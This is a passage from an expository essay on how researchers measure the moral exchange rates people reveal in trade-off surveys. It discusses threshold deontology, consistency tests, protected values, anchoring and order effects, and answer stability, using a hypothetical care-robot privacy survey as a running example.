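Ryazanov and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of threshold deontology. Someone who judged only by consequences would accept 99 deaths to save 100 people, while an absolutist would not kill one person to save a city. Philosophers who defend threshold deontology usually have in mind catastrophes such as the destruction of a city or a nation. If about half of people already accept killing one to save two, most ordinary people's thresholds are far lower than those examples suggest.

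The verdicts alone cannot establish that people reason this way. Suppose that a person permits killing only when

lives saved / lives taken > k.

Multiplying both sides by the number of lives taken and rearranging gives

lives saved − k × lives taken > 0.

The second line describes someone with no rule against killing, who adds up lives but counts each person killed as k people. The two would agree on every case in every series. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge a similar rival theory, subjective utilitarianism, in which people choose whatever has the most personal value to them. They prefer threshold deontology because it explains why people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, but giving more weight to harm that a person causes would also explain this. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants the exchange rate, because k is the exchange rate under either theory.

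### Consistency within one person

Testing whether individuals weigh lives consistently requires giving each of them many cases. In the war study, Guzmán and colleagues had each participant judge the 21 scenarios under two of three descriptions of who was taking part willingly. Killing one civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, depending on the scenario. Most scenarios also allowed compromises that killed some civilians and some soldiers. People who made any compromises did so in 58 per cent of the scenarios that allowed them, so these choices were not slips.

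Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference to test whether choices like these could come from one stable ranking of outcomes. Two of the war scenarios show how the test works.

| Scenario | Options, in millions of deaths |
|---|---|
| First | 6 soldiers; or 1 civilian and 4 soldiers; or 2 civilians and 2 soldiers; or 3 civilians |
| Second | 7 soldiers; or 1 civilian and 4 soldiers; or 2 civilians |

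Suppose someone chooses three million civilian deaths in the first scenario, where the alternative was one million civilian and four million soldier deaths. The choice implies that three million civilian deaths are at least as right as that mixture. In the second scenario, the same person chooses the mixture over two million civilian deaths. Together, the answers imply that killing three million civilians is at least as right as killing two million, with no soldiers dying in either case, which contradicts a preference for fewer deaths.

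The axiom extends this to chains of choices of any length. If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of others, that x is at least as right as y, no choice may show that y is more right than x. Guzmán and colleagues apply the test to the numbers of survivors and assume that saving more of one group is always better if the other group loses nothing. The two answers above also fail this test.

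A participant could violate the axiom up to 152 times in 21 scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as the average participant did, but with no link between one answer and the next, had a median of 45 in the version where neither group was willing. Real participants had a median of zero. In that version, 71 per cent of them never violated the axiom, compared with 77 and 78 per cent in the other two.

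Those percentages somewhat overstate how consistent the participants were, because a person who gives the same extreme answer 21 times cannot violate the axiom. About 31 per cent gave the same extreme answer every time when neither group was willing. The people who compromised are a fairer test, and 59 per cent of them had no violations. When Guzmán and colleagues took perfectly consistent sets of answers and changed one answer in each at random, only 39 per cent of the altered sets had no violations. So most people who compromised were very consistent, although the session lasted about 15 minutes and didn't test whether they would answer the same way a month later.

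Their answers also changed sensibly with consent. Guzmán and colleagues counted an answer as incoherent if it meant more deaths in a group when its members were unwilling than when they were willing, with the numbers held fixed. Of the 1,378 people who could have given such an answer, 62 per cent never did.

### The weight of a civilian

The researchers then fitted a formula to the average answer in each scenario. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the rightness of an outcome is

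v = α^(1 − r) × c^r + (1 − α)^(1 − r) × s^r, where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The number α is the weight of civilians, and σ measures how strongly people respond when killing a civilian saves more soldiers. The estimates of σ were close to 2 in all three versions, and at exactly 2 the formula becomes much simpler:

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s).

The square roots mean that each extra survivor in a group adds less than the one before, which is why the formula favours compromises. They also make the exchange rate depend on the ratio of surviving soldiers to surviving civilians. One more civilian is worth √(α / (1 − α)) × √(s / c) soldiers, so the rate is twice as high when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive as it is when equal numbers survive. With a weight of 0.80, a civilian counts for two soldiers, not four, when equal numbers survive.

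| | Civilians supported the war | Neither group willing | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of civilians, α | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Value of one civilian in soldiers, if equal numbers survive | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Participants who always spared every civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Participants who always saved every soldier | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Participants who switched between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |
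| Participants who compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |

The formula fits the average answers almost perfectly, but it may describe few of the participants. When the soldiers had volunteered, 46 per cent of people gave one extreme answer throughout, so averaging their answers gives an intermediate value that none of them chose.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues designed their experiment to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that people feel an emotional alarm against harming others and use slower reasoning to count the lives at stake. Greene and a colleague had suggested that the alarm might be non-negotiable, meaning that people can't weigh anything against it. If so, people should either spare every civilian or save every soldier, and any choice in between should be a mistake.

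In a 2023 letter, Greene objected that his theory leaves room for such compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the objection missed their main point, that the compromises were consistent with one another. They argue that no version of the theory explains this consistency. The version Greene cited, in which emotion and reasoning combine into one judgment, doesn't specify how many civilians should die.

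The results are strong evidence against the idea that aversion to harm is an alarm that nothing can outweigh, at least for the majority who compromised. They are much weaker evidence against a theory in which that aversion is one weight among others, because a person who applies fixed weights would also answer consistently. To represent the dual-process theory, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who gave extreme answers and compromised only at random, a version of the theory that Greene disowns. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concedes that the theory needs revision but cites studies of patients with brain lesions as strong evidence for two distinct processes.

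A person can make consistent compromises by consciously following a simple rule, such as always sparing half of the civilians and half of the soldiers. These choices maximise c × s, so they satisfy the axiom, except perhaps where rounding to whole millions interferes. Guzmán and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that only an unconscious process of optimisation could produce consistent compromises. They argue that a person reasoning deliberately would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. The share of soldiers saved rose as bombing became more effective, so the average participant was not following the halving rule, but some individuals may have been.

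### People who never switch

The 14 per cent who spared every civilian when neither group was willing aren't necessarily absolutists, because no scenario offered more than seven soldiers per civilian. A person who would start bombing at 20 would have given the same answers. Many of the refusals also depended on whether the soldiers had volunteered. When they had, 36 per cent always spared the civilians. The civilians opposed the war in both versions, so a flat rule against killing them would apply equally to both, and most of the 36 per cent can't have been following one.

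Psychologists call a value protected if a person says that it must not be traded for any amount of something else. Such a value implies an infinite exchange rate, which can make a survey's results unusable. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if one respondent says no sum of money could compensate for the loss of a forest, the average value of the forest is infinite, whatever everyone else says. A median would stay finite as long as fewer than half of the respondents refused to trade, but it would not resolve a conflict between two people's absolute values.

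Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see whether people maintain such refusals when questioned. In the first, 50 students considered 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with pipes that contain lead. They called 57 per cent of the acts unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify each one. The students found an example for about half of their refusals but withdrew only about a tenth of them.

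In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants had to look for exceptions to only half of their list, so the other half served as a comparison. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent in the first half and stayed at 46 or 47 per cent in the other. The effect is real but hard to interpret. The instructions said that, if people tried, they could possibly imagine benefits that would justify an exception, so some participants may have changed their answers because the researchers seemed to expect it.

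### Small risks and small amounts

A more revealing test makes the violation smaller. If a loss is infinitely bad, a one-in-ten-million chance of it is infinitely bad too, and no finite benefit can justify the risk. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

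| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value | Protected value, and immoral even to risk the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 17% |

People in the middle column had said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then, but they approved it in 43 per cent of cases when the risk was smallest. Answers like these can reveal an exchange rate. A person who approves at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 1,000 treats the harm as between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Baron and Leshner propose measuring protected values this way, using small risks or amounts and extrapolating to larger ones. They leave open whether these people would accept the extrapolation.

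*Protected Values* (1997) offers absolutists a possible defence by arguing that protected values are rules about actions, not rankings of consequences. "Never destroy a species" might forbid bulldozing the last habitat of a plant without forbidding every act that has a remote chance of harming it. Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* supports this account. It found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with allowing it by doing nothing. Such a person might refuse to wipe out two species even to save twenty. But the defence doesn't cover the people in the last column of the table, who had generally said that even risking the harm was immoral, yet approved the wheat in 38 per cent of cases at the lowest risk. There were only 12 of them, so the percentages are rough.

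People might also treat a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so they may be misjudging the probability while holding values as absolute as they say. Baron and Leshner therefore varied the amount of harm as well, for example from 1 to 125 square miles of forest cleared by loggers. As the amount rose, approval fell about as much for protected values as for values that people were willing to trade. When there was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence, people approved of violating their protected values more than half of the time.

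This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every case involved a risk of at most 1 in 10, so nobody had to accept a small but certain loss. The software also refused any rating that favoured a worse case over a better one, so someone whose answers wavered at random could produce only a flat line or a slope in the expected direction. People also approved of the actions twice as often if they rated them before stating their principles.

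### Money against the sacred

Some people refuse a trade because they object to the comparison itself. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied taboo trade-offs, which put a price on something that people hold sacred. Participants responded with moral outrage and with what the researchers call moral cleansing, or efforts to restore their sense of being decent. Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet* quotes their definition of a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance". On this view, even thinking about the trade can feel contaminating. Someone who refuses it may be showing what kind of person they are, and would have little reason to work out at what point they would switch.

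According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, the same people often accept a trade when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice in which something sacred will be lost either way. Baron and Leshner also found flexibility when they asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes embodied protected values, participants favoured one of them in 53 per cent of cases, almost as often as when neither did (57 per cent). In 66 per cent of the conflicts between protected values, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either programme.

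The exceptions people found to their own refusals were also mostly trades of like for like. In the experiment with 63 people, participants looked for exceptions to 51 refusals and found 33. In 20 of these, they would give up some of a thing to save more of it, such as one species to save several. Only nine involved a different kind of benefit. A person who would refuse every question that set lives against money may therefore still have a switching point in a series that sets lives against lives.

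### How to read a refusal

Suppose Frank, another user of the care robot, wants silence at every level of the series, even when the chance of serious injury is 50 per cent. The formula implies that he thinks an injury is at most twice as bad as a breach of his privacy. But his answers might mean any of several different things.

He may believe that only he should decide what his family knows. In that case he will want silence even if the injury is certain and could kill him, and even if the robot's message said only "please ring your father". Or his switching point may lie beyond the end of the series. He might want an alert at 80 per cent, or at 50 per cent if the injury were a bleed in the brain instead of a broken wrist. A chance can't go above 100 per cent, so to find a very distant switching point the researcher would have to make the injury worse or the breach smaller. Patients who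 refuse gene therapy at every level of risk raise the same problem.

Frank may also be protesting at the question, perhaps because he finds it insulting to weigh his dignity against a percentage. Economists who ask people to put a price on a forest get many answers like this, which they call protest responses. One remedy is to name a sum and ask only whether the person would accept it. For Frank, a question about calling a nurse might work better than one about his family.

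Frank may instead doubt the robot. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, participants could say that exceptions to a rule exist but that people can't recognise them, so it is best never to make one. They chose this answer in 9 per cent of cases. If Frank thinks the robot will mistake a nap for a coma, better sensors could change his answer without changing his values.

How a researcher can use Frank's answers depends on why he refuses. If he is an absolutist or has a distant switching point, the upper limit of two is correct and usable. If he is protesting, or doesn't believe the percentages, his answers don't show how bad he thinks an injury would be, and the researcher could reasonably leave him out of the data. But leaving out everyone who refuses would also remove the people who care most about privacy, which would shift the group's average towards sending alerts.

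## How far does the answer depend on the way the series is built?

Frank's answers are hard to interpret because he never switches. Clara's may be hard to interpret too, even though she switches between 5 and 10 per cent. Whoever wrote her series chose the opening case, the range of risks and the order of the questions, and any of these choices might have moved her switching point.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

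Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of them would really have to buy at these prices, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

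The next experiment used something that nobody sells, because students might try to guess the shop price of a product. The researchers played a 30-second electronic scream to 132 people, nearly all of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same about 50 cents, and asked a third group nothing. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds lasting 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and did this three times for each length. The average price was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 44 cents in the group asked nothing and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. But within each group, people asked for more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same in all three groups.

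Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values, that almost anything can tip the first choice within that range, and that later choices then follow from the first. Suppose a care-robot user is sure about wanting silence below 3 per cent and an alert above 9 per cent, but could go either way in between. The series has only one case in that range, at 5 per cent. Whichever answer the user gives there, the full set of answers switches cleanly from silence to alert once, but the injury comes out as 20 to 50 times as bad as the breach if the answer is "alert", and 10 to 20 times as bad if it is "silence".

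Orderly answers therefore don't show that their overall level means anything, and neither does passing a consistency test. Ariely and colleagues point out that people can pass such tests by remembering their earlier choices and matching later ones to them. Most participants in the war study passed one, which is good evidence that they kept their answers in line with one another, but not that a civilian's weight would still have been 0.61 after a different opening question.

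Agreement between people is no better as a check. In another of the experiments, 53 students answered a question about either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against one another in groups for payments to hear the sound. Over nine rounds, bids within each group drew closer together, but the bids of groups with different anchors stayed apart. A panel that discusses its answers until the members agree, like the one that weighed the symptoms of mountain sickness, could settle on an arbitrary figure in the same way.

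### Weaker effects in later studies

The shopping result has not replicated well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment in a Los Angeles laboratory with a computer-generated number in place of the social security number. They analysed the lowest prices at which 79 students said they would sell six goods. The correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. The exception was a financial calculator, for which students with numbers in the top fifth asked about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. But when a new group of students said how much they would pay for the calculator, those with numbers in the top fifth offered only 0.7 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, so the first result may have been chance.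 Anchors had no detectable effect on how much people valued lotteries.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 25 cents after the 50-cent question and 20 cents after the 10-cent question. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It was 0.26 in the replication, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71. Maniadis and colleagues put the original at 0.94, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.38. The intervals overlap, and the new data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one. Like the original study, the replication counted every price above a dollar as 101 cents. Without that rule, its two averages were almost identical.

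Anchors have a much larger effect on numerical judgments in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect size (g) of 0.83, which remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to answer well. That fits the replications, since both paid people according to their answers and Fudenberg and colleagues used random numbers. The evidence is less settled for preferences than for factual estimates. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier results on preferences as inconsistent.

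A graded series has neither of these protections. The care-robot user loses nothing by answering carelessly, and the first percentage doesn't look random. If the interview opens at 50 per cent, the user may reasonably suppose that falls are often that dangerous. The replications make it doubtful that an obviously irrelevant number can triple a price, but they are weak evidence that a number that seems informative would have little effect.

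### The opening case

One of the original experiments used a graded series and no money. Ariely and colleagues gave 59 people in Berkeley a taste of Gatorade mixed with vinegar and a sample of the unpleasant sound. They asked half of them whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink or one minute of the sound, and asked the other half about three minutes. Everyone then worked through a list that set the drink against increasing durations of sound, from 10 seconds to eight minutes, with a separate list for each of three drink sizes. On average, people switched from choosing the sound to choosing the drink at 82 seconds if they had first been asked about one minute, and at 162 seconds if they had been asked about three. Both groups accepted more sound to avoid a larger drink, so each group's answers looked consistent, but the three-minute group accepted about twice as much sound to avoid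 the same drinks. The true effect may be smaller, because the experiment had few participants and the other experiments replicated weakly.

Choices between two options may resist anchors better than open questions do. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, anchoring disappeared in the two studies that replaced the usual format with a visual scale or a forced choice between two answers. But those studies were about estimates, and every line of the drink list was also a choice between two options.

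The first anchor also seems to outlast later ones. In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds and answered questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the third sound, students who had begun with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, even though they had just considered 10 cents. Those who had begun with 10 cents and had just considered 90 asked for 45 cents. The opening case of a series therefore deserves more care than any other. If all participants start from the same level, as in the classic time trade-off, any shift it causes affects everyone's answers and doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

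### The range and spacing of the levels

A quantity can seem large or small depending on what else is on the list. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment in which Frederick and Fischhoff asked people to price household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. Some people priced only a small or a large quantity, while others priced both. The price difference between the two quantities was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both. Frederick and Fischhoff expected people in such studies to respond to a quantity's position within the range they saw, but hardly at all to which range the researcher had picked.

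Suppose, as an extreme case, that a care-robot user always switches halfway down the list. The exchange rate then depends entirely on the list.

| Chances of injury on the list | The user switches between | Badness of the injury, in privacy breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 5% and 10% | 10 to 20 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | 20% and 30% | 3.3 to 5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60% | 30% and 40% | 2.5 to 3.3 |

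The first two lists start and end at the same values and differ only in their spacing. Real users presumably consider the percentages as well as their place on the list, so they would shift less than this. But even a modest pull towards the middle of the list matters when a researcher compares exchange rates from surveys with different ranges.

### Rising and falling order

Direction affects prices as well as hearing thresholds. In a version of the sound experiment with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, Ariely and colleagues gave half the students the shortest sound first and the other half the longest. These are the average payments that each group asked for:

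| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Each group's first answer seems to have anchored the rest. The opening prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close even though one sound was six times as long as the other. The first group then raised its price and the second lowered its price, so they ended far apart. For the same 300-second sound, one group wanted 50% more than the other. Researchers would still face this problem if they suggested no number, because participants supply the anchor themselves.

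The Bologna replication found a difference in the same direction. Students who heard the sounds in rising order asked for 24 to 40 per cent more than those who heard them in falling order, depending on the anchor group. This difference is about as large as the 29 per cent difference between the study's 10-cent and 50-cent groups.

### Cases seen alone or side by side

Some numbers mean little until people have something to compare them with. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first got higher ratings. People who saw both preferred the second, because they could tell that 5,000 jobs was a lot.

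Seeing cases together can also change how people weigh risks to life. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 395 people about plans that would save two people but raise the risk of death for four bystanders. Some plans raised the risk from 0 to X per cent and others from X to 100 per cent, where X was 50, 75, 85 or 95. Each participant rated one plan alone, then saw it beside its partner and said which was better. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would find the two plans equally good when X was 50.

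One plan raised the risk from 0 to X per cent, and the other raised it from X to 100 per cent. When participants rated each plan separately, the two received almost the same rating at an X of 75. At 95, participants clearly favoured the second plan, which adds 0.2 expected deaths, over the first, which adds 3.8. When they compared the plans side by side, they preferred the first plan at an X of 50, 75 or 85, and even at 95 they had no significant preference.

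These balance points imply very different exchange rates. Let a be the average badness of one percentage point of risk between 0 and X, and b the average badness of one point between X and 100. When the plans are equally good,

X × a = (100 − X) × b, and therefore b / a = X / (100 − X).

b is three times a if the balance point is 75, and 19 times a if it is 95. Both figures are rough, because the study tested only four values of X and only about 50 people rated each plan on its own. But these limits can't easily explain the change at 95, from a clear preference to none.

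Ryazanov and colleagues tentatively treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments. Direct comparison may prompt people to think about what matters to them, or it may only make the words "100 per cent" stand out. The better format probably depends on the decision. A committee choosing between two plans sees them side by side, whereas a robot's user experiences one fall at a time. A graded series is between the two formats, since participants judge one case at a time but with the earlier ones in mind.

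### Earlier dilemmas

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers, even when they look unrelated. In two well-known dilemmas, someone can save five people from a runaway railway wagon, in one by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike, and the order mostly changes their view of the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect.

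A follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, reports on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effect of order. Nor was the effect smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

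Fifteen seconds is a short time for reflection, and a long discussion might do more to reduce order effects. But researchers can't eliminate these effects just by recruiting experts or asking people to think carefully. If a survey about care robots first asks whether the robot may film its user in the bath, sending a message to the family may then seem trivial by comparison, or respondents may become more protective of privacy in general, and it would be hard to predict which.

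### How often serious cases appear

People also adjust their standards to the mix of cases they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants began to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

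A series with many low-risk cases and few dangerous ones could therefore make a 5 per cent risk look serious, and the user would ask for alerts at lower levels. Adaptive questioning changes the mix of cases during the session by leaving out clear-cut ones. The effect may not have time to develop over five or ten questions, but it has more time in a long session of pairwise comparisons.

### When the quantity hardly matters

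In all these examples, people's answers change noticeably as the quantity changes. In other cases they barely change, which economists call insensitivity to scope. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Kahneman and Knetsch of how much people would pay to clean up polluted lakes in Ontario. The amount for one lake was statistically indistinguishable from the amount for all of them.

An exchange rate drawn from such answers depends on the unit in the question. Suppose people would pay $40 for one lake and also $40 for a hundred. The first answer values a lake at $40 and the second values it at 40 cents. More generally, if people would pay W for n units, and

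W = c × n^b, then the price per unit is W / n = c × n^(b − 1).

Here c is the price of a single unit, and b measures sensitivity to quantity. If b is 1, the price per unit is the same for any quantity. If b is 0, the price per unit falls to a tenth when the quantity is ten times as large.

For the long sounds, b was lower when calculated from different students' first answers than from the same students' answers to both lengths. Students who priced the 600-second sound first asked for only 1.37 times as much as students who priced the 100-second sound first, so b is about 0.17. That works out to $0.86 per 100 seconds of noise when the question was about 600 seconds, compared with $3.78 when it was about 100. When the same students priced both lengths, b was about 0.36 in the group that heard the shortest sound first and 0.53 in the other group. This fits a wider pattern that Ariely and colleagues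 describe, in which answers depend far more on quantity when each person judges several quantities.

A low b can reflect diminishing value. The first clean lake may matter more to people than the hundredth, since one is enough to swim in. This explanation is less plausible for the sounds, because earlier research had found that people hardly get used to them or grow more sensitive to them. It also can't explain why b depends on whether a person is asked about one length or three. The larger figures may also be wrong, because a researcher who asks about three lengths is hinting that length should matter.

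The care robot raises the same problem if its message can go to more than one person. Suppose a user switches at a 10 per cent chance of injury whether the robot would tell one relative or ten. If each relative told counts as one breach, indifference with n relatives means p × I = n × B, so I / B = n / p. By this calculation, the injury is 10 times as bad as a breach if the robot tells one relative and 100 times as bad if it tells ten. A researcher should ask about the number of people the robot will contact in practice, and ask a separate group about another number to see how much the rate depends on it.

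### What a better design can detect and remove

Some of these biases are easier to detect than to remove.

| Counter-measure | What it can detect | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting levels | The pull of the opening case | The pull on a group's average, after a correction |
| Several orders | A difference between rising and falling series | Errors that are equal and opposite in the two orders |
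| Split samples, in which different groups see different versions | Effects of range, earlier cases, joint viewing, the mix of cases and the unit | The influence of earlier cases, if the researcher uses only first answers |
| A range that extends past both ends | Switching points beyond a shorter list | The cut-off, but not a pull towards the middle |

Random starting levels don't cancel the pull automatically. In the earlier example, opening at 50 per cent moved users' switching point from 8 to 12 per cent. That is 4 of the 42 points between 8 and 50, a fraction w of about 0.095. Suppose the researcher now opens half of the interviews at 2 per cent and half at 50. If w stays the same, the first half will switch at 7.4 per cent and the second half at 12. The gap reveals the bias, but the overall average is 9.7, which is still too high. To correct it, the researcher divides the gap of 4.6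 points by the 48 points between the starting levels, which gives w again, and then solves

12 = (1 − w) × s + w × 50

for the unanchored switching point s, which is 8. The correction assumes that the pull is proportional to distance. It works for a group average but not for one user, whose own w the researcher would need to know. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, draw on more than 50,000 estimates to show how poorly researchers can measure one person's susceptibility to anchors.

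Averaging over orders also assumes that the right answer lies halfway between the groups' answers. The two groups in the sound experiment wanted $5.56 and $3.65 for 300 seconds, and nothing in the data shows that the midpoint is right. A third group that heard the sounds in random order would give another figure to compare, but it wouldn't show what the right answer is.

Ryazanov and colleagues used a split sample after noticing that participants tended to favour the zero-start plan more in the comparison if they had already rated it alone. They showed new participants only the comparison. This group was still undecided when X was 95, so the earlier rating had not caused that result. When X was 50, the group preferred the zero-start plan by 2.9 points on a scale that ran to 5, compared with 1.9 points among people who had rated a plan first. The earlier rating may therefore have weakened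 a preference without reversing it. A split sample can also show that two formats give different balance points, such as 75 and 95, but the researcher still has to decide which to use.

Extending the list to run from 0.1 to 90 per cent gives nearly every user who would switch at all a chance to do so, but it also shifts the middle of the list and changes the mix of cases by adding more clear-cut ones. Testing two groups with different ranges would show whether this matters. At present, researchers may only be able to detect effects of the mix itself. Gilbert, one of the psychologists who ran the dot experiments, said in Medical Xpress (2018) that nobody yet knows how to prevent them.

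All four measures compare versions of a survey, so they miss any bias that every version shares, such as the effect of telling an abstract story instead of a detailed one. They also work better for groups than for individuals, because each person, like Clara, sees only one opening case and one order. A researcher could question her again a week later from a different starting level, but she may remember her first answers and stick to them.

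## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Suppose Clara answers the care-robot series again a week later, with the same cases in the same order. If her answers differ, the range, the spacing and the opening case can't explain the change. Most surveys question each person only once, so they can't check for this. The studies that do repeat their questions measure stability in different ways, and their headline figures can't be compared without conversion.

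### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were the same every time. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. Study One had 30 recruits and showed each repeated comparison once per session. Study Two had 82 recruits and showed each one twice per session, so a participant could judge the same two patients 20 times.

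The measure was response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. Someone who picks patient A 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80 per cent. With two possible answers, the minimum is 50 per cent.

Three of the repeated comparisons in Study Two were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while patient B was morbidly obese, would gain 10 years and would be unable to work. Participants chose A 99.7 per cent of the time, and response stability was above or very close to 99 per cent in all three. In the other three comparisons, some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. In the one that split participants' choices most evenly, patient A had an elderly dependant and had waited two years longer, while patient B would gain ten more years of life and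 could work twice as many hours. Average stability in these three was 86 to 88 per cent, with individuals ranging from 50 to 100 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six comparisons.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Their simplest comparisons gave one patient one advantage and the other seven. For example, patient A would gain 15 years and patient B only 10, but B had more dependants, a longer wait, no criminal record and four other advantages. In their hardest comparisons, each patient had four advantages. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the advantages were more evenly balanced.

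These figures exclude people who dropped out early. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404. The smaller studies kept only people who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. People willing to compare 60 pairs of patients day after day may be more careful than those who drop out, in which case the true rate of deviation is higher.

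Both teams also discarded unusually slow responses. In the hard comparisons of Study Two, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds in one comparison, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer). Discarding slow responses probably removed a larger share of these answers than of the usual ones.

### From deviations to reversals

If Clara departs from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time, it is tempting to conclude that she has a 10 per cent chance of answering differently next week. The chance is nearly twice that. Suppose that she asks for an alert with probability q each time, independently of her earlier answers. Her two answers differ if she asks for an alert and then for silence, which has probability q(1 − q), or for silence and then for an alert, which has the same probability. Her reversal rate, the chance that she answers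 the same case differently on two occasions, is therefore

2q(1 − q).

With q at 0.9, the reversal rate is 18 per cent. It reaches its maximum of 50 per cent when q is 0.5.

The formula describes one person, and applying it to a group's average gives a figure that is too high. If Alma never deviates and Bert deviates 20 per cent of the time, their average deviation is 10 per cent. But their reversal rates are 0 and 32 per cent, so the average is 16 per cent, not 18. In general, if d is the average deviation and v is the variance of the deviation from person to person, the average reversal rate is

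2 × [d(1 − d) − v].

The next table applies both formulas to Study Two.

| Comparison | Share choosing the more popular patient | Average response stability | Reversal rate if everyone deviated equally | Reversal rate allowing for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy ones | 99% or more | 99% or more | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| First hard one | 63% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Second hard one | 53% | 86% | 24% | 19% |
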